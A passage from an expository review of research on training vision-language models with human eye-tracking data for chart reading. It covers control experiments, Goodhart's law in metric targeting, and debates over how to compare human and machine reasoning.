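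Training on gaze helped more when there was less data. With a quarter of the training set, it raised InternVL2-8B's accuracy from 60.2% to 64.1%, slightly above the 63.6% the model reached with half the set and no gaze.

These gains apply to a narrow task, and training on yes/no answers made the models much worse at answering other chart questions. InternVL2-8B's ChartQA score fell from 83.3% to 50.3% after training on answers alone, and to 53.1% after training with gaze as well. When the training answers were full sentences, the model scored 77.3% without gaze and 79.9% with it. Gaze reduced the loss in both cases but did not eliminate it.

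### Would the wrong gaze have worked too?

Earlier research on photographs gives reason for caution about such gains. *Taking a HINT* (2019) reported a 5% improvement in visual question answering using human attention maps for only 1.5% of the questions. Its method, HINT, penalises a model when it ranks image regions differently from people.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with deliberately wrong maps. HINT with human maps raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Accuracy reached 48.0% with maps that highlighted the regions people considered unimportant, and 48.1% with random maps, even when the random maps changed throughout training.

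This happens because the test has a different mix of answers from the training questions, so a model that has learned which answer usually goes with a type of question does badly on it. Almost any extra penalty can weaken these habits, and HINT also lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. Shrestha and colleagues got 48.9% on the test with a simple penalty that used no information about image regions.

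Human data can still help. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) used Das and colleagues' human maps for photographs. On questions whose mix of answers differed from the training set's, its method raised accuracy from 28.8% to 31.2%, while random maps lowered it to 27.5%. But besides training the model to match the maps, VisFIS trains it to answer when only the important regions are visible, to have low confidence when only the unimportant ones are, and to ignore the unimportant ones when both are visible.

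Salamatian and colleagues didn't test whether training on mismatched gaze would also improve their model. Their method produced larger gains when the training set was small. This could be because the model learns from gaze where to find evidence, or because training on any gaze map makes it less likely to memorise the training answers. Training on gaze maps from other charts would help to separate these explanations. Using gaze recorded for a different question about the same chart would be a stricter control.

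The details of the method also matter a lot. The researchers tried several variations on TinyLLaVA, which scored 62.6% without gaze.

| Version of gaze training | Correct answers | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Version used in the main experiment | 63.8% | 0.39 |
| KL divergence instead of squared error | 62.4% | 0.31 |
| Focal loss instead of squared error | 61.1% | 0.34 |
| Dice and cross-entropy loss instead of squared error | 60.4% | 0.19 |
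| Narrowest blur on the gaze map | 62.9% | 0.28 |
| Widest blur on the gaze map | 61.5% | 0.49 |
| Last ten layers instead of the first ten | 60.2% | not reported |
| All layers | 57.3% | not reported |

Six of the eight versions left the model less accurate than training without gaze. One of those six, the version with the widest blur, scored best on all three of the study's measures of alignment. The researchers apparently compared the versions on the same questions they used for the final results, so TinyLLaVA's reported gain of 1.2 points may be too high. This matters less for InternVL2-8B, because they chose the main settings mostly from tests on TinyLLaVA.

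### Hiding the places people looked at

A rise in correlation doesn't show that a model relies more on the evidence people use. To test whether it does, Salamatian and colleagues blurred or blacked out parts of the charts and asked both versions of InternVL2-8B the questions again. The figures in brackets are changes in percentage points.

| Change to the chart | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and gaze |
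|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Blur the places people looked at | 61.0% (−4.3) | 60.8% (−7.1) |
| Black out the places people looked at | 60.1% (−5.2) | 59.9% (−8.0) |
| Blur everything else | 64.1% (−1.3) | 66.8% (−1.1) |
| Black out everything else | 62.9% (−2.5) | 63.7% (−4.2) |

Blurring the places people had looked at removed the gaze-trained model's whole advantage, but blurring other places made little difference. This is good evidence that the model's extra correct answers depended on details where people had looked.

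The results from blacking out regions are less clear. The gaze-trained model's performance fell more than the other model's, whether the researchers removed the places people looked at or the rest of the image. For both models, removing the places people looked at reduced performance about twice as much as removing the rest. So gaze training may also have made the model more sensitive to damaged images in general. Blacking out random regions of the same size would help check this.

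Both models also still answered about 60% of the questions correctly without the parts of the chart that people had looked at. If guessing gives 50%, the model trained on answers alone kept about two-thirds of its lead over chance. The models may have got some of these correct answers from the rest of the chart and others from the wording of the questions, most of which GPT-4o wrote. Asking the questions without a chart would show how well the models can answer from the wording alone.

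In the same test, blurring lowered the correlation between the model's attention and human gaze from 0.42 to −0.17. This is encouraging because it shows that the model's attention depended on what it could see in the places people usually look. If gaze training had only taught it where people usually look on a page, its attention should have stayed there after blurring.

### Using gaze to write reasoning

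Sarch and colleagues used 6,411 of their 7,109 eye-tracking trials to create examples of reasoning for training. A large model, Qwen3.5-122B, received the image, the question and usually a list of the person's fixations. It wrote step-by-step reasoning with coordinates for the evidence, without seeing the correct answer. The researchers sampled 25 attempts per trial, discarded those that were wrong, repetitive or contradictory, and trained the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate the rest.

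They compared six kinds of training data:

- **No-Gaze:** the large model wrote its reasoning without any fixations.
- **Gaze-All:** it had to write a step for every fixation.
- **Shuffled:** it did the same with fixations from the wrong trial.
- **Gaze-Subset:** it could leave out fixations but not add other locations.
- **Gaze-Guided Reasoner (GGR):** it used the fixations as hints, and could leave some out or add locations of its own.
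- **Raw-Gaze:** the data consisted of the person's own fixations and transcribed speech, with nothing written by the large model.

The table shows accuracy across six benchmarks, two of which use charts. The gaze score is in bits per fixation, where an even map scores zero and the human reference scores 1.97.

| Training data | Correct, all tasks | Correct, charts | Gaze score |
|---|---|---|---|
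| Before training | 55.5% | 64.3% | 0.46 |
| No-Gaze | 64.2% | 75.1% | 0.71 |
| Shuffled | 55.8% | 69.1% | 0.01 |
| Raw-Gaze | 50.2% | 53.6% | 0.96 |
| Gaze-All | 55.9% | 69.3% | 1.04 |
| Gaze-Subset | 62.8% | 74.8% | 0.82 |
| GGR | 65.3% | 74.6% | 0.84 |

The models trained to copy human gaze most closely had the highest gaze scores but some of the lowest accuracies. Training on raw gaze even made the model less accurate than it was before. A model that can refer back to the whole image gains little from copying how people look at the same thing repeatedly or check things they then rule out. Gaze-All taught the model to keep re-examining what it had already seen, often until its reasoning became confused or got stuck in a loop.

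In this version of the training, shuffling the fixations so that they no longer matched their images reduced the gaze score from 1.04 to 0.01 but left accuracy almost unchanged.

The flexible version, GGR, did better, but most of its gain over the original model didn't come from gaze. The No-Gaze model gained 8.7 points by imitating the large model's reasoning. GGR scored 1.1 points higher than No-Gaze overall, mainly because of visual search, but 0.5 points lower on charts. Its lead over Gaze-Subset is hard to interpret because the large model wrote the GGR examples in one stage and the Gaze-Subset examples in three.

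Some evidence suggests that the content of the fixations helped GGR. Training on a shuffled version of its data gave 63.4%, below both GGR and No-Gaze. The researchers also trained Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B and found the same order, with GGR first, then Gaze-Subset, then Gaze-All. They don't report a No-Gaze version of either model, so these results support using gaze selectively but don't show that using gaze was better than not using it.

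### Further training without gaze

In the next stage, Sarch and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers questions and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Correct answers made up 95% of the reward, and following the required format, which included giving at least one coordinate, made up the rest. None of the reward was based on human gaze.

GGR and No-Gaze both scored 68.8% overall, and 78.0% and 77.8% respectively on charts. Any accuracy advantage GGR had gained from gaze was gone. But its gaze score had risen from 0.84 to 1.15 bits, and No-Gaze's had risen from 0.71 to 0.99, while Gaze-All's stayed at about 1.03.

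GGR's score rose mainly because its points covered more of what people had looked at. The share of fixations near one of its points went from 42% to 60%, while the share of its points near a fixation stayed at 84%. GGR also led No-Gaze by 55% to 50% when the researchers counted only the first ten points from each, so the extra coverage didn't come only from writing more points.

A human-like location is more useful if it supports the claim beside it. Sarch and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol judge one randomly chosen point and the claim next to it in each answer to 1,500 questions. After reinforcement learning, the claim was supported and the point was on or near its target in 74.9% of GGR's answers, compared with 70.5% of No-Gaze's. Two people checked 100 of the judgements and agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol on 84–90%, depending on the measure, but agreement beyond chance was only moderate (κ between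 0.31 and 0.57).

So training on gaze improved the match between text and image but not the final answers. This could help someone check a model's reading of a chart, because the coordinates would more often lead to the right place. But a better match doesn't establish that the model used that place to reach its answer. In a few of the paper's examples, attention was concentrated near a coordinate while the model was writing it, but that attention may only help the model write the coordinate.

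The two models also reasoned differently. Another model counted six behaviours in their written reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points more often each behaviour appeared than in the original Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Behaviour | GGR | No-Gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a different region | +3.9 | +1.0 |
| Dividing the task into steps | +18.7 | −4.1 |
| Using a landmark to find something | +8.1 | −4.3 |
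| Defining what should count | −1.1 | +6.4 |
| Re-examining earlier observations | +2.8 | +15.7 |
| Checking a result | −6.6 | +25.7 |

GGR used more of its reasoning to find evidence, while No-Gaze used more to check an answer it already had. On the oil question, for example, GGR might use the month labels to find the April and August points before reading either price. These counts describe what the models wrote. Both models reached the same accuracy, so neither approach was clearly better.

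GGR's sequence of locations was also somewhat more human-like than No-Gaze's. Sarch and colleagues divided each person's fixations into five periods, and GGR's points matched people's gaze better in all five. They also compared the order of each model's points with the order in which people looked at places, giving partial credit for nearby locations. They subtracted the score for a shuffled sequence to remove the effect of choosing the same places in any order, and GGR still scored higher. Nobody has reported whether this holds for charts alone.

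### When alignment and accuracy come apart

Across the two studies, alignment and accuracy sometimes rose together, as with InternVL2-8B. But ChartGemma became much more aligned and hardly more accurate, and training on raw gaze made Qwen more aligned but less accurate. Accuracy can also rise without alignment. Training InternVL2-8B on answers without gaze raised its accuracy from 50.9% to 65.4%, while its correlation with human gaze stayed close to zero.

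One of Sarch and colleagues' experiments suggests that the written reasoning in GGR's examples contributes more to accuracy, while the coordinates produce nearly all of the resemblance to gaze. Training on only the written reasoning gave 61.9% accuracy and a gaze score of zero, while training on only the coordinates gave 58.6% accuracy and a gaze score of 0.78 bits.

Salamatian and colleagues see a consistent link between alignment and accuracy. Their evidence includes three training runs of ChartGemma and a comparison of four models, in which the more accurate models also matched human gaze better. This evidence is too limited to show that one causes the other, particularly since most of their variations on TinyLLaVA raised alignment but lowered accuracy.

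VisFIS offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. Ying and colleagues analyzed four million predictions, along with maps meant to show what had influenced each one. When the maps were faithful, accuracy was about 90% for predictions whose maps best matched the human reference and 12.5% for those with the worst matches. The match had almost no relationship with accuracy when the maps were unfaithful. The scenes were computer-generated and had exact labels for the relevant objects, so the figures may not apply to charts. But they suggest that making a map more human-like is useful only to the extent that the map is faithful.

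The full VisFIS method gave the highest accuracy in these tests, although its maps matched the human reference less well than those of a model trained without VisFIS, so the match isn't something to maximise.

### When gaze becomes the target

If a model hasn't been trained on human gaze, a high correlation between its attention and gaze could mean that it uses similar evidence to people. Gaze training adds a loss that trains the model's attention to match gaze, which is enough to explain a high correlation afterward.

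A model can also reduce the gaze loss without changing how it gets its answers. Salamatian and colleagues' loss applies to an average over many attention heads. If half of those heads have little effect on the answer, training could shift their attention to where people looked and leave the other half unchanged. The average map would then move about halfway towards the gaze map, while the answers stayed nearly the same. ChartGemma's results are roughly what this would produce, but nobody has tested whether it happened.

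This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that monetary measures broke down once central banks adopted them as targets. It adds that training a neural network always turns a measure into a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) similarly argues that even if a score for explanations was valid for the models it was first tested on, it may not be valid for later models built to score well on it.

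*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the probability of very large differences between the measure and the goal. ChartGemma's result resembles the weak form. The results for the widest blur and the raw gaze data resemble the strong form, since the gaze score improved but accuracy fell.

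Testing on new charts, as both studies did, shows that a model has learned to predict gaze rather than memorised particular maps. But even on new charts, the score is less useful as evidence of similar reasoning once a model has been trained to predict gaze. Better evidence comes from results that the training didn't target, such as the effect of blurring a region or a separate check of the model's claims.

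The No-Gaze model's alignment is also more informative than GGR's, even though it is lower, because no stage of this training used human fixations. Its gaze score still more than doubled, from 0.46 to 0.99 bits. Some of that rise probably came from learning to give better coordinates, and the large model it imitated may itself have learned from locations marked by people. But the rise is some evidence that learning to solve these tasks leads a model to point to the places people look.

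## What should count as matching human reasoning?

A model can resemble people in some respects and not others, so any measure of the match has to specify which respects count. It could compare answers, errors, where the model and people look, which features they depend on, or the order of their steps. Each of these comparisons can show a match when the reasoning differs or a mismatch when the reasoning is similar, as these invented cases based on the oil question illustrate.

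| Standard | Counts as a match but shouldn't | Fails to match but shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | A model subtracts the lowest price on the chart from the highest, and these happen to be April's and August's | Two readers judge the rise by eye, and one says 23 dollars and the other 27 |
| Same errors | A person picks July through carelessness, and a model picks it because shrinking the image blurred the labels | A model uses a person's method but never makes a careless slip |
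| Same places | Two readers look at both points and the axis, but only one subtracts | One reader goes back to the axis three times, and the other remembers the scale |
| Same dependence | The model that subtracts the lowest price from the highest reacts correctly when either point moves slightly | The chart prints each price beside its point, and one reader uses the printed prices while the other uses the axis |
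| Same order | A model gets the answer some other way, then writes an explanation in the human order | One reader finds August before April |

Dependence is usually the most informative of these, but testing it takes more than one small change. Suppose a short version of the oil chart runs from March to August, with April lowest at 20 dollars, August highest at 45 and June at 38. The model that subtracts the lowest price from the highest gives the correct answer, 25. If August rises by 5 dollars, the model's answer correctly rises by 5, and if June rises to 40, the answer correctly stays the same. A larger change, raising June to 50, exposes the mistake, because the correct answer is still 25 but the model answers 30.

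Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) describe a similar result in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. They trained an image classifier to tell closed outlines from open ones. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people, who seem to do this by following the line as a whole. But when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance, while people who saw white lines instead of black ones still scored 91%.

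The researchers then trained a second network that could use only small pieces of the image, 33 pixels wide. It reached almost 90% accuracy without seeing a whole outline, apparently because a loose end on a short edge was enough to identify an open outline. The first network did well even on images that hid this clue, which suggests that it wasn't relying on it. The experiment therefore showed that the task doesn't require a human-like method, but not which method the first network used.

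### Which person is the standard?

Some chart questions are too hard for almost everyone, as reading a value from a stacked area chart was in Nobre and colleagues' study. Suppose nine out of ten readers treat a layer as if it started from zero, so they look only at its upper edge and the axis. The tenth also looks at the lower edge, whose value has to be subtracted.

| | Upper edge | Lower edge | Axis | Legend |
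|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mistaken readers | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| One careful reader | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Average of all ten | 48% | 3% | 39% | 10% |

A model overlaps with the average by 97% if it divides its attention like the mistaken readers, but by only 73% if it divides its attention like the careful reader. On this question, a high score mostly means that the model shares a common mistake.

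Using only people who answered correctly would still include some who guessed. Suppose 20% of people can read the value and the rest guess among four options. A quarter of the guessers will be right, so 40% of people answer correctly, and half of those never read the value. Asking for a number instead of offering options reduces this problem. Leaving out everyone who was wrong also discards the data a designer needs most.

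Experts guess less, but their kind of expertise matters. An oil trader may remember 2020 prices well enough to hardly need the axis, while a statistician may read the chart carefully and know nothing about oil. Many comparisons don't include enough detail to tell which kind of expertise the participants had. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) note in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that studies may not report how many people took part or how expert they were.

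The average reader isn't a fixed standard either. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve a set of abstract visual puzzles, describes its average as "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at the given rate of pay. Paying more for correct answers or increasing time pressure could change that average. According to the paper, whether any person can solve a problem at all is likely to be a more lasting measure.

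An average across readers can also fail to describe any of them. If half the readers of the oil chart read both prices from the axis and the other half judge the gap by eye, the average gaze map mixes two methods, and a model could match it perfectly without resembling either group. It would be better to group readers by strategy first, then test whether the model matches one group as closely as that group's members match each other.

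Much of the difficulty comes from using human data both to describe how people read charts and to define good reading. A description should include wrong readings as often as people make them, but a standard for good reading should depend on the chart and the question. For example, readers need the lower edge of a stacked layer to work out the layer's value, even if nine out of ten ignore it. People can help identify such evidence, but whether it is necessary doesn't depend on how many of them use it.

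It is easy to confuse reading charts accurately with reading them as people do if we overestimate how well people read. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". When Lee and colleagues' charts contradicted well-known facts, people made many mistakes reading them, so a model that always followed those charts would match these people less closely because it read more accurately than they did.

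### Do the limits have to match?

A model and a person may know the same things and still behave differently because they face different limits. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity because they have poor control of their hands, but they show that they know about it by staring longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats.

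Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, all drawn from existing experiments:

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. Researchers put a simple model of the retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that still fooled them. The changes that worked made the cat look more like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it briefly.
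- **Give people machine limits.** Some classifiers label a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd. But they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each.** Rats and adults both learn from rewards, but an experimenter wouldn't pay the rats in dollars. Likewise, the best images for testing a machine may differ from the best ones for testing a person.

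Funke and colleagues provide the evidence for the third. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs until people could barely recognise the object, then cropped them slightly more. The share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71, while the corresponding drop for machines was only 0.14. But the researchers had chosen the crops to suit people, so the difference didn't show that only people depend on precise details. When Funke and colleagues chose crops in a similar way for a neural network, its probability of the correct answer fell by 0.99, which showed that it was just as sensitive to small losses, but to different ones.

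This matters for chart experiments that hide parts of the image. Salamatian and colleagues blurred the places people had looked at. A model that relied on other parts of the chart would have seemed insensitive to the blurring, no matter how heavily it depended on those parts. A fairer test would also search for the smallest region whose removal makes the model fail.

Researchers could match other limits on the oil chart. They could blur it and let the model request one sharp patch at a time, much as people do in BubbleView, or show people the chart at the low resolution the model receives. Instructions are often unequal too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work noting that people may get practice trials while models get none.

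Firestone doesn't expect every difference to disappear. The paper's main example of a deep difference is judging whether two shapes are the same. On one such problem, people needed about six examples, while the best of several networks was still near chance after a million. Funke and colleagues then trained a deeper network, pretrained on photographs, on 28,000 images per problem, and it did well on all the same-or-different problems. With only 1,000 images, it did worse on these than on problems about spatial arrangement. Even then, the comparison with people is uneven, because people have a lifetime of visual experience.

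Firestone had limited the claim to the networks tested and to efficient learning, so the new result doesn't refute it. But the result does show that it's risky to treat one model's failure as a general difference between people and machines.

Matching limits also answers only some questions, such as whether a model has an ability that the usual test conceals. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers neglect this possibility, as they use the distinction between performance and competence almost entirely to doubt language models' successes and rarely to explain their failures. But someone who relies on a model to read a chart depends on how it actually performs. If the software shrinks the image until the labels are illegible, the model's ability to read a larger one doesn't help the user.

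### Can a good prediction show a shared method?

Closely matching results, even on a fair test, may not show that a model and a person work in the same way. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues (2023) challenge the common argument that neural networks are good models of human vision because they predict people's errors and brain activity. They argue that a good prediction doesn't show which features of the image produced it. They want researchers to run more experiments that vary one feature at a time to test a hypothesis, as psychologists do with people.

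The same problem arises with charts. On many line charts, the highest point has a label beside it. When a question asks for the maximum, people may look at that point because it is the highest, while a model may attend to it only because it is labeled. Their attention maps could match on a thousand such charts. A few charts with the label moved to another point would be more informative, because they would show whether the model attends to the maximum or to the label.

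*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) shows that a system very different from people can still predict where they look. In a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide, people who heard the verb "eat" tended to look at a picture of a cake, the only edible thing in the scene. Psychologists take this as a sign that people predict what comes next in a sentence. The new study computed saliency maps for CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, and these also favoured the cake. CLIP wasn't trained on gaze and can't generate text, so it can't be predicting the next word the way a language model does. It may simply have learned to associate eating with cake. People may partly rely on such associations too, but the match between the maps and human gaze can't establish that on its own.

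The journal printed Bowers and colleagues' paper with commentaries from other researchers. In one, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms* (2023), Linsley and Serre accept that networks often rival human accuracy with strategies unlike people's. But they see this as a fault in how researchers train the networks, and argue that better data and methods could fix it.

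In their published response, Bowers and colleagues say that nearly everyone in the debate, including them, expects neural networks to play an important part in modelling human vision, and that everyone seems to agree psychology is needed to improve the models. Bowers told the podcast Brain Inspired that he is "a fan of neural networks in a lot of ways" but objects to how people test them and what those people claim. So the remaining disagreement is more about what evidence would show that a network is a good model of human vision than about whether one could ever be. For charts, Bowers's side is more convincing, because so many features of a chart occur together.

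### Does accuracy make models less human?

For years, more accurate image classifiers tended to be better models of human and monkey vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that this trend has stalled or reversed on three datasets.

Two of these are recordings from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects. On the first, more accurate classifiers predicted the neurons' activity better, up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Classifiers at that level explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' activity, and more accurate ones predicted it less well. On the second, a 2023 model that was better than people at classifying the photographs predicted the neurons' activity about as well as a small model from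 2019.

The third comparison is closer to the chart studies and builds on work that Fel and colleagues published in 2022. In an online game called ClickMe, people taught a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the most useful parts of photographs. The researchers correlated the resulting maps with gradient-based saliency maps from classifiers. The best-matching classifier's maps explained about half of the variance in the human maps, and more accurate models matched less well. Some of these models relied on backgrounds, textures and watermarks.

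Part of this third decline may come from the saliency method. Many of the newer classifiers are transformers, and Bang and colleagues found that transformers' gradient maps are harder to compare with human ones. The method doesn't explain the results for neurons, which involve no saliency maps. All three comparisons use photographs and models that name objects, so it isn't clear whether chart-reading models show the same decline.

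The decline can be avoided. Fel and colleagues also developed a method called harmonization, which trains a classifier to match human maps while it learns to name objects. According to Linsley and colleagues, harmonization made the models' maps more human-like and also improved the models' predictions of neurons' responses in the inferotemporal cortex. The second result is more convincing because the training didn't target it.

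A smaller experiment shows how a model's design can change the relation between accuracy and resemblance to people. In *EVA*, Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) built a classifier that sees an image through a few small glimpses and chooses where to take each one. They trained it only to name the object, then compared its sequence of glimpses with people's eye movements. The gaze score in the table subtracts the score a model would get by always looking at the centre. That strategy does surprisingly well on the usual measures, according to *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*.

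| Version | Correct answers | Gaze score |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration controls, weaker image network | 62.4% | 0.057 |
| Stronger image network, no exploration controls | 70.0% | −0.023 |
| Both | 79.8% | 0.064 |
| Both, with a different pretrained network | 76.1% | 0.080 |

The exploration controls adjust how widely the model searches and how much each new glimpse affects its answer. With a stronger image network and no controls, the model was more accurate than the first version, but its gaze was less like a person's. Pan and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". With the stronger network and the controls together, the model did better on both accuracy and gaze, so the tax depended on the model's design. However, the gaze scores are all low, and the images were tiny photographs of ten kinds of object.

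VLMs and people can also perform comparably while using different strategies. Sarch and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kerkouri and colleagues, *Matched outcomes, divergent gaze*, as evidence of this and for the point that people's sequences of fixations vary and reflect limits that VLMs don't have.

### Should models read charts as people do?

One argument for wanting a model to reason like people is that this makes it easier to predict and check. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared decision aids whose errors were like people's with aids with the opposite pattern of errors. People considered the human-like aids more useful, accurate and predictable. If a model tends to fail on charts that people also find hard, its users have some idea of when to be careful.

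But an adviser that seems useful may not correct the most mistakes. Suppose a person and a model each misread 20 charts out of 100. If they misread the same 20 in the same way, they will never disagree, so all 20 mistakes will go unnoticed. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on only about 4 charts. On about 32 others, exactly one of them will be wrong, and the disagreement will give the person a reason to look again. A model is therefore better as a second opinion if its mistakes differ from the person's.

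Pan and colleagues also argue that human-like glimpses let people inspect how a model reached its decision. Their model does leave an unusually good record, because it can use only what its glimpses show. The same restriction would produce an equally complete record even if the glimpses came in a very unhuman order, though a person might find it harder to follow. An ordinary VLM receives the whole chart at once, so making its attention look human wouldn't give users such a record.

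The case for letting models differ from people is that some human habits, such as looking back at the price axis, compensate for human limits. A model without those limits may do better without the habits, as happened when Sarch and colleagues used fixations as hints instead of making the model copy every one. Linsley and colleagues want more human-like models for studying the brain, but they accept that unfamiliar strategies may be highly valuable for tasks such as analysing medical images.

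A model that reads charts differently from people still needs a sound method. The classifiers that relied on watermarks also used a strategy unlike a person's, and it would fail as soon as the watermarks disappeared. The way to tell a better method from a shortcut is to change the chart and check the answers, and human gaze data adds little to that test. For most practical uses, resemblance to human reasoning is worth having where it helps someone understand or check the model, but it doesn't justify losing much accuracy.

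### Different purposes, different standards

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends being clear about which aspects of human behaviour a model should capture. For charts, the right aspects depend on what the model is for.

Someone auditing a model needs to know whether its answers depend on the right evidence. For the oil question, the auditor could change the values for April, August and other months by various amounts, change the scale of the axis, and alter things that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the line. The correct answer to each version comes from the data behind the chart, so the audit doesn't need a human reference. Afterwards, people test whether the evidence the model points to helps them catch its mistakes.

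A designer who uses a model in place of readers needs the model's error rates to change with the design as people's do. Suppose 40% of readers misread one version of a chart and 20% misread another. One model misreads them 10% and 5% of the time, and a second model 40% and 38%. The second is closer to people's error rates on average, but the first shows much more clearly which version is better. If the designer also wants to know how many readers will struggle, the rates themselves have to match. The model should be compared with the chart's intended audience, including people who misread it, and the simulated readers should differ from each other about as much as real ones do.

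Cognitive science has the most demanding standard, because a theory of chart reading has to explain how people get their answers. The theory must reproduce both correct readings and common mistakes, and predict what happens when an experimenter changes one feature of the chart. It should also get surprising cases right. In visual search, the models in *Human-Like Attention?* matched people's overall pattern of difficulty but missed the shortcut that makes one crowded display easier. As a next step, the paper suggests comparing people's fixations with the models' attention on the same displays.

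For this purpose, the model should have human limits. If people look back at the price axis because they forget the scale, a theory should predict that they do so less often when the chart prints the prices beside the points, and more often when the axis is harder to remember. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) takes this approach to scenes, using a VLM that sees sharply only at the point where it looks. Its fixations became human-like as it learned to understand as much of the scene as possible. A similar model for charts would have to decide when another look at the axis was worthwhile, and experimenters could compare its decisions with people's.
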